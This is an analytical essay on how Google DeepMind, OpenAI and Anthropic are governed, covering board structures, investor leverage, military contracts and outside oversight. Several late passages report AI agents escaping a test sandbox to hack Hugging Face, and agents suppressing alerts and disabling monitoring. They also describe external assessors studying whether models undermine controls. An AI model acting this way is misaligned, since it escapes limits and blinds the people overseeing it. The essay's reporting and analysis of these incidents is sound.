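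An oversight board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and Musk attended. Four months later he helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google. The board does not seem to have met again. People who know enough to judge an AI lab often have a stake in another one, so independent directors are harder to find for a lab than for a news organization. Reuters, for example, has been served by retired judges, few of whom had plans to start a competing news agency.

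### The plan to become a separate company

DeepMind's leaders then tried to free the lab from Google's direct control. Mallaby describes the attempt in a chapter of *The Infinity Machine* (2026) that the magazine Colossus published. He interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and spoke to about a hundred other people, but the terms and figures below rest on his account alone. He let Hassabis comment on the book before publication without promising to change anything, and says that Hassabis disliked his writing about the attempt to leave. This is some evidence that Mallaby did not write the chapter to please Hassabis.

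Google had reorganised in 2015 under a new parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind's founders wanted it to have its own board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside. To overrule DeepMind, Alphabet would have needed the votes of at least two outsiders. Alphabet's one-third share of the seats would have been the maximum allowed for the owner of a ring-fenced British bank.

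In 2016 the talks produced a term sheet, a normally non-binding summary of a proposed deal. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive the year before, objected. Google has called itself an "AI-first" company since 2016, according to *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis's announcement of a later merger. That may be why he opposed a plan that would have put some of Google's best researchers under a board on which the company could lose a vote.

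The founders also had a $5 billion plan to leave Google. Mallaby says Google was spending nearly $1 billion a year on DeepMind's research in London, so $5 billion would have paid for about five years. The founders were free to resign, but Google owned the company and would have kept its code and computers. The threat to leave still gave them some leverage, because much of DeepMind's value lay in its researchers, who might have left with them.

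Another version of the plan would have turned DeepMind into a "global interest company", meant to serve the world and not only its owner. Company law has no such category, so the protection would have depended entirely on the wording of the founding documents. By 2018 the proposed terms included $15 billion of funding over ten years. This plan also failed, and Google ended the talks in 2021.

Even if the deal had been signed, DeepMind would have run short of money. The funding would have averaged $1.5 billion a year, about 50% more than Google was already spending, which must have looked generous in 2018. But in 2026 Mallaby cited leaked documents suggesting that OpenAI would have to raise $660 billion by 2030. To keep up with its rivals, an independent DeepMind would have had to ask Alphabet or another large company for more money long before the ten-year deal ended in 2028. Although DeepMind's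 board could have voted down Alphabet's requests, Alphabet could have attached conditions to the next payment.

The founders also sought a separate board too late. Unlike Chugai's family and managers, they negotiated after the sale, when they could get only what Google was willing to give.

### The merger with Google Brain

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google hurried to respond. "This is war," Hassabis told Mallaby. Fortune (2023) reported that Alphabet announced in February 2023 that it would move DeepMind from "Other Bets", the group's more speculative businesses, to its corporate costs. In April Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's AI lab in California, to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive.

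Hassabis had not won the legal separation he had sought for years, but he now led the development of Google's most capable AI models. This probably gave him more say over how Google built AI than he would have had running a separate research company. Mallaby considers the merger a success because Google overtook OpenAI within about two and a half years, though it soon fell behind again.

The merger also made the 2014 promise to ban military use of DeepMind's technology less clear. The ban's scope was reasonably clear while DeepMind was a separate lab. But the merged unit's Gemini models draw on the work of both labs, so Google could argue that the promise does not cover them. It is not publicly known whether Google has ever made this argument, or whether the two sides formally cancelled the promise.

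### The end of the weapons pledge

Google's best-known public promises on military AI date from 2018. Thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several had resigned. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google decided not to renew the contract. Google then published AI principles that ruled out using AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. In the same year, DeepMind and Hassabis personally signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control.

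Google removed both bans from its principles on 4 February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. He has argued that AI companies need to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. In a later interview he said that "nothing's changed about our principles", which Turner thinks contradicts the announcement. Hassabis may have meant that Google still weighs the harms of each project against its benefits. But a company that promises to weigh harms can decide that a weapon is worth building, which the 2018 principles were supposed to prevent.

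Nobody outside the company had to agree to the change. Google had written the principles, and it could rewrite them whenever it liked.

### The Pentagon contract

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The contract names two purposes for which the technology "is not intended" and "should not be used": mass surveillance within the United States, and weapons that act autonomously without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon.

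Other terms restrict Google. Turner wrote at the time that the company "affirms it can't veto usage" and commits to modifying its safety filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, read the contract similarly, saying that Google has to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon offered a firmer guarantee against some kinds of surveillance, but warned that OpenAI had published less of its text.

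The clause on filters is the most troubling for a safety team. When researchers discover that a model can help with something dangerous, they would normally tighten its filters, but this clause lets the customer have them loosened. The researchers also cannot see how people on a classified network are using the model. Turner points out that developers look for signs of deception by reading the reasoning a model writes out. On a classified network, military staff would have to learn to do this themselves.

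Close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan in early May that the number had reached about a thousand. Google did not back down, telling staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. According to the researcher, the memo did not mention the contract, and some colleagues still had not heard of it. Google had a commercial reason to sign, since OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had ordered the military to stop using products from Anthropic, which had refused such terms.

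Employee protest had worked in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened the staff's position, and that Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists where they had organised. If so, Google's promises had depended on its employees' ability to protest effectively, and the company reduced that ability long before it signed the contract.

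In May a group of DeepMind's London staff began campaigning for union recognition. According to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service. The company says it will negotiate in good faith. A union might restore some of the staff's leverage, but recognition alone would not let it veto a contract.

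### Turner's counter-proposal

Turner had spent about two months trying to stop the deal from inside. The only detailed account of that effort is his own, and he openly criticizes the people he describes. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and an oversight system, and sent it to Hassabis in early April.

The proposal called for a seven-member review body, with two members from Google's cloud business. Google's chief scientist, then Jeff Dean, would have chosen the members. The body could have delayed a contract by up to ten days, and its advice would not have been binding. But if Google overrode it, the decision would have been disclosed to all the company's AI staff in a yearly report. The body's powers would have been modest compared with those of The Wall Street Journal's committee.

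Hassabis referred the proposal to senior policy staff. Turner writes that fairly junior employees gave it a first review and that the senior staff never got back to him. Google signed its contract a few weeks later.

Turner had also hoped that Dean would threaten to resign. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge and publicly backed Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner infers that Dean did not threaten to resign, because otherwise the contract would contain at least one binding limit. This is a guess, since Dean may have pushed hard in private and lost. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, in which case Google could have kept its old promise only by giving up the deal.

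Google's internal ethics review seems to have stopped at least one military project, a drone contract that the company withdrew from bidding on. Turner counts this in Google's favour but doubts that the same process can deal with the Pentagon contract. A reviewer can reject a drone project because its purpose is obvious. If a contract covers every lawful purpose, Google may never learn what the customer is doing and so has no specific use to reject.

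### The reorganisation of 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over with the title of senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis presented the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* as one Hassabis wanted. Hassabis wrote that it would give him "time and space to focus on the big picture".

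Others saw his decision to step back differently, and *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) describes two competing explanations for it. Google had commercial reasons to want a change. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines, and in April co-founder Sergey Brin had urged hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). However, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* notes that Google did not attribute the change to the delays.

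Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was shifting from London to California and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to California and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London.

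The change reduced Hassabis's formal authority, whoever wanted it. He ran the lab as chief executive, but Pichai, in his message, describes Hassabis's new role there as "advising across models and research". A company's board chair can be powerful, but Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, and neither man's message mentions a board with any say over it. Dean left the company on the same day to start a public benefit corporation, with Google as a founding investor. Google said the two moves were unconnected.

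Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility out of DeepMind. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), they would join global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy, in early September. Their work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises the Journal's report, says some of them feared that without access to Gemini's developers they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

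Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". That could be true, since a team near the top of the company may get more attention than one inside a lab. But global affairs has to defend Google's models to governments, so its managers have an obvious interest in reassuring results. Unlike McNeil's quality unit, Google's responsibility staff had no legal power to reject a product, so they depended much more on access to developers and on managers who would listen.

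### Influence instead of structure

Hassabis told Mallaby that he had originally hoped to ensure safety in a "trustless" way, one that did not depend on anyone's goodwill. He later decided to focus on "creating real trust" so that he could help decide safety questions as they arose. He also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis.

His experience gave him reasons to think so. DeepMind's oversight board seems to have met only once, and one of the people who attended later founded a competitor. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive in 2023 and had to take him back within days. Outside boards also tend to learn about problems late, as the Journal's committee did when the paper's editor resigned. The head of a lab hears about problems early and can change a plan before anyone announces it. Google had good reason to listen to Hassabis, a Nobel laureate whom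 rivals would have been glad to hire.

Mallaby argues that one careful lab does not make AI much safer if the others keep racing, so he thinks only governments can enforce standards on all of them. He also doubts that Hassabis would have improved matters by resigning to become a professor.

The weapons pledge is hard to reconcile with this argument. Hassabis ran Google DeepMind when Google dropped the pledge, and he signed the announcement. He may have argued against the change and lost, or he may have come to believe that the ban was a mistake. In the second case, the commitment disappeared despite his influence, because it depended on him and he had changed his mind. The proposed board of nine might have agreed with him, but he would have had to persuade some people who did not work for Google.

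The Pentagon contract is weaker evidence. Turner argues that if being included in decisions were worth much, Hassabis would have won at least one binding limit. But people who use their influence in private leave little evidence of what they prevented, and Turner accepts that Hassabis may have averted something worse. The Pentagon was also demanding much the same terms from every supplier. The contract does show that Hassabis's influence did not preserve the promise he had obtained in 2014, when he had a company to sell.

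Hassabis's change of job exposes a more practical weakness, because he cannot pass on the trust he spent more than a decade earning from Google's leaders when he hands the chief executive's duties to Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu may care just as much about safety, and after 13 years at DeepMind he presumably has some influence. But he reports to Pichai and has no known agreement to rely on if they disagree. If the founders had secured a charter and an independent board, he would have inherited those protections with the job.

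### What DeepMind kept

Hassabis's approach looks better when judged by DeepMind's research. Google paid for years of work that had no obvious product. DeepMind spent four years on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. When the team's leader called the goal impossible, Hassabis replaced him, and the work eventually won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It brought Google prestige, and the freedom to do such research helped the company hire scientists. Roche had similar reasons to leave Genentech's laboratories alone. AlphaFold is good evidence that Google valued independent research, but little evidence of whether Google would let the lab refuse a profitable use of its work.

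Hassabis also used his position to promote safety outside Google. According to Mallaby, he suggested to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that Britain host an international conference on AI safety, which took place in November 2023. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute, and a DeepMind scientist became its chief scientist. The head of a smaller independent lab might have found it harder to get the prime minister's attention.

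DeepMind also has a written safety commitment, the Frontier Safety Framework, which it published in May 2024 and has since revised several times. The framework describes levels of ability, for example in cyberattacks or biology, at which a model could cause severe harm. It sets out how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will apply.

This framework was at first voluntary, like the AI principles that Google rewrote in 2025. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish one and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they do not. The framework therefore has an outside enforcer, which DeepMind's founders never obtained through negotiation. Google still writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change.

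## OpenAI and its dependence on Microsoft

Microsoft has never held a majority of the votes in OpenAI, whereas Google owned DeepMind outright. By November 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but still had no seat on its board. That month the board used its strongest legal power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft. Within five days it had agreed to take him back.

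### A nonprofit board and a cap on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed far more money than donors would give, so it created a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investment. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The board chose its own new members, so no investor could replace the directors.

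Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and much more in later years, partly as computing power. OpenAI agreed to run its models on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In return, Microsoft received a capped share of the profits and a licence to use OpenAI's models in its own products. The licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the lab had built it. DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained a similar promise from Google. Under both arrangements, the larger company could keep using anything short of AGI.

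### The Bing test in India

The two companies also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that some of his colleagues believed the test used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release once it found out.

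Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the newspaper published the story, Microsoft corrected itself and said that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4. It conceded that the safety board had not reviewed the test before it ran, but said the board had approved it afterwards. OpenAI responded to Kokotajlo and other critics with a general defence of its safety record. Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave much the same account of the test in court in 2026, according to NeuronFeed, a technology news site.

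The test seems to have done little harm. But Microsoft already had a copy of the model and ran it on its own computers, so the safety board could not physically stop a test and depended on Microsoft to report one. According to Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, one of OpenAI's directors learned of the test from an employee in a corridor after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

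### Five days in November 2023

Other incidents added to the directors' distrust. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that Altman had misrepresented the legal department's position on launching a later model, GPT-4 Turbo.

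By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the policy researcher Helen Toner and McCauley. A majority could dismiss the chief executive, and nobody outside the board had a right to block the decision.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned that evening.

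On Saturday, investors and senior staff pressed the board to reverse its decision. Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday. The board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days. It had also asked Anthropic about a merger over the weekend, without success. Late on Sunday night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group.

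On Monday employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 500 of about 770 employees had signed by that morning, and 738 (96%) eventually did. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised to match the employees' pay.

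Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, although no investor had the power to remove them. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

### Why the board gave way

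Microsoft had enormous leverage over OpenAI because it supplied the computers, could slow its payments and had a licence to the models. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". His offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to leave much more credible, because they could go on working together with the same models and the same kind of hardware. Without it, 700 people would have had to find a new employer or wait for Altman to raise billions of dollars.

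But the pressure on the board began on Friday night, two days before Nadella's offer. Nadella had also said that he wanted to work with Altman wherever Altman ended up, so the episode was not Microsoft giving an order. Microsoft had no vote, and moving the whole staff there would have been expensive and disruptive for Microsoft too.

The share sale gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back, although it does not prove that they signed for the money. Many admired him, and others feared for the company's survival. Campbell, who worked on safety, testified that she had thought his return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. Murati was the source of some of the complaints against Altman but was also "concerned about the company completely blowing up", Khaleej Times reported.

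The directors made their own position much worse by failing to line up a lasting successor, prepare the staff and investors, or give the public a specific example of Altman's dishonesty. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the old board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

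The board handled Altman's firing poorly, which probably explains why it had so few allies by Monday. It could not wait for tempers to cool because OpenAI depended on Microsoft. A better-prepared board might have kept enough of the staff to survive, but it would still have needed Microsoft, which had not wanted to lose Altman, to keep supplying the company with computing power.

### The restructuring of October 2025

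The crisis also led OpenAI to try to change its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 the company proposed to become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose, and to end the nonprofit's control. Investors wanted a conventional company. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had reserved the right to cut a planned investment by at least $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

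The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have sued to stop the plan. In a letter quoted in *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, they told OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had spent a year and a half investigating the first plan and then the revised one. This is a substantial success for outside enforcement, because the nonprofit kept control even though the investors had wanted to end it.

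The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft received roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft and OpenAI Announce Revised Alliance, Loosening Exclusive Ties* (2026). Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The restructuring also removed the old limits on investors' returns.

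The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. The memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed the day before the restructuring gives the foundation's board "sole power" to appoint the company's directors (California Attorney General, 2025), so Microsoft's 27% stake gives it no vote on their appointment. The foundation can also remove directors. The memorandum does not describe this power as "sole", so other shareholders may also be able to remove them, but the foundation would still choose the replacements.

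The foundation must agree in writing to several kinds of change, and California's attorney general must hear about the most important ones first.

| Proposed change | Who decides within OpenAI | Notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| The company's stated mission | The company, with the foundation's consent | At least 21 days before the foundation consents |
| A change of control of the company | The company, with the foundation's consent | At least 21 days before the foundation consents |
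| A material cut in the rights of Class N shares | The company, with the foundation's consent | At least 21 days before the foundation consents |
| The company's governance guidelines | The company, with the foundation's consent | None specified |
| The safety committee's authority | The foundation | Advance notice, with no set period |

Advance notice is a weaker power than the veto the Reuters trustees hold, but it gives California's attorney general time to sue before a change takes effect. He can hire experts at the foundation's expense. The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes over the memorandum, which OpenAI cannot end without his consent. Delaware's attorney general is also entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

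### The safety committee

The strongest safety provisions concern the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. It can order the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract must give the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as the directors.

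The company's directors also have a stricter duty than the law normally imposes on directors of a public benefit corporation. They must decide safety and security questions by the mission alone, without considering shareholders' returns. For example, they could not lawfully cut a model's testing short to avoid losing revenue. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, welcomed this as a critical foundational requirement.

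The memorandum also covers resources, which most protections in earlier cases left to the owner. The company must give the foundation the staff, models and research access it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The committee could in principle use this right to obtain engineers and computing power for its own tests.

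The weakness is that the foundation's board and the company's board are largely the same people. Anyone on both boards has to supervise their own work, which the memorandum addresses with annual training on their separate duties. It also required the foundation to have, within a year, one director besides Kolter who served only on its board. The foundation met the deadline in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site, this made two such directors out of eleven.

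The same site argues that personal investments further weaken the board's independence. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. These shareholdings do not show that the terms were bad for OpenAI. But the board itself decides which directors count as independent, and it has an obvious interest in classifying them that way.

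In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit tried to overrule the business and lost. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen overlooked this when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The present board has better legal tools than its predecessor, but it also has more reason to avoid another fight, because the foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. At that valuation, a 10% fall in the company's value would cost the foundation $13 billion.

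### A looser contract with Microsoft

OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft. In the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. An independent panel would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI that it had built AGI.

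In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI expanded its existing $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years, according to THE Journal. Quartz (2026), citing earlier coverage, reported that Microsoft considered suing both companies for breaching its exclusive rights. Microsoft instead agreed to a new contract, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April. Under its terms, Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and its cloud gets new products first, but OpenAI can also sell them through Microsoft's rivals. The contract also caps OpenAI's revenue-share payments and, according to THE Journal, means Microsoft no longer has to decide how to respond if OpenAI reaches AGI.

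A future board could therefore threaten to move work to Amazon if Microsoft opposed one of its decisions, an option the directors did not have in 2023. But OpenAI has promised to buy $388 billion of computing from Microsoft and Amazon, and it has to earn or raise that money. If the board delayed a model, OpenAI would still have to pay the bills that the model's sales were meant to cover, so it may not be much freer to accept lower sales than it was in 2023.

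### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it, sued to reverse its change from nonprofit to business. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. Michigan Public reported that OpenAI and Microsoft might also have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion.

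The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury found, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Mendocino Voice (2026) explained that the claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the claim against OpenAI.

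Fortune (2026) pointed out that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk still got much further with his private lawsuit than the directors of Ben & Jerry's, who mostly lost for lack of standing, but he had a fortune to spend on lawyers and a rival AI company that stood to gain. Few donors to a nonprofit have either, so the attorneys general are the most realistic outside enforcers of OpenAI's mission.

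### Pauses and a withheld model

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training the following month and moved resources to safety. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

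In both cases, OpenAI held back for safety at a commercial cost, and Microsoft had no vote to prevent it. It is unclear whether Kolter's committee made either decision. OpenAI's managers had their own reasons to be careful after a humiliating incident, with California already investigating. The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release that the managers wanted, so its most important power remains untested.

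### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

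Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the conduct he describes as risky. OpenAI replied that every major lab faces the same problem and that he had singled it out. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack and said it had strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

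Boone describes claims of public nuisance and deception, which Bonta could have brought without the 2025 memorandum. Still, Bonta, who negotiated OpenAI's safety promises, has shown that he is willing to take the company to court. He went to court only after the damage, although the memorandum entitles his office to meet the company's senior managers every quarter. Those meetings can provide early warning only if the managers know about a problem and mention it.

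### The embedded assessors

After the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic had made a similar pledge and has begun to carry it out with the evaluator METR. On 16 November OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models.

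Apollo Research's and Transluce's assignments at OpenAI are narrow and short. Apollo has a team of six there for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The team is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them or on their successors. It will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. Transluce has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

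Critics told NPR that this falls well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule could discourage employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

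The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took a more balanced view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but he agreed that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. One term favours the assessors by letting Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders should be able to tell whether it found no problems or was restricted in looking for them.

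The assessors can inform the public, the safety committee and the attorneys general, but they cannot stop a release. OpenAI also sets the terms of their access, whereas the FDA's inspectors had a legal right to enter McNeil's factories. Apollo's four months end in the spring of 2027, and OpenAI can then decide whether to let it continue.

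## Anthropic and its large investors

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, slightly more than Microsoft's share of OpenAI, but their shares give them no say in who runs the company. The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021 now control the election of a minority of its directors, and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the majority. Amazon and Google still have considerable influence because they supply Anthropic with computing power and have promised it conditional funding.

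Many details about Anthropic and its large investors became public on 26 October 2026, when the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for listing its shares. Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, as Anthropic (2026) announced the next day. The company sold shares to the public at $83 each and, at the same price, sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia.

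### Shares without votes

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the final prospectus puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in October, Amazon's stake would be worth about $219 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one of Amazon's contracts caps its stake at 12%. The prospectus figure is above that cap, so the contract may count shares differently.

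Anthropic has five classes of share, which separate votes from money to an unusual degree.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
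| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' single share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors, so the founders can fill all three seats. If Amazon sold its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares would generally convert into voting Class A shares, but the buyer would only share the remaining 49.9% with the other shareholders.

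Anthropic therefore depends on its two large investors but is not a subsidiary of either. Neither holds close to a third of the votes, the share at which Delaware law might treat an investor as a controller, and neither can replace directors who vote to delay a model.

### Chips, loans and revenue targets

The investors' contracts give them powers beyond those that come with their shares. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue, although Anthropic redacted the targets in the published version. If a three-month delay made Anthropic miss a target, Google could hold back money without mentioning safety. Some of Amazon's funding also depends on milestones. Before the filing, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* put Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion.

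Anthropic needs Google's money less than it did. Google bought about $10 billion of shares at the listing, which cut the funding still available under its agreement from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, on top of the $131 billion it already had (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Google's remaining $10 billion equals about 4% of the combined $248 billion.

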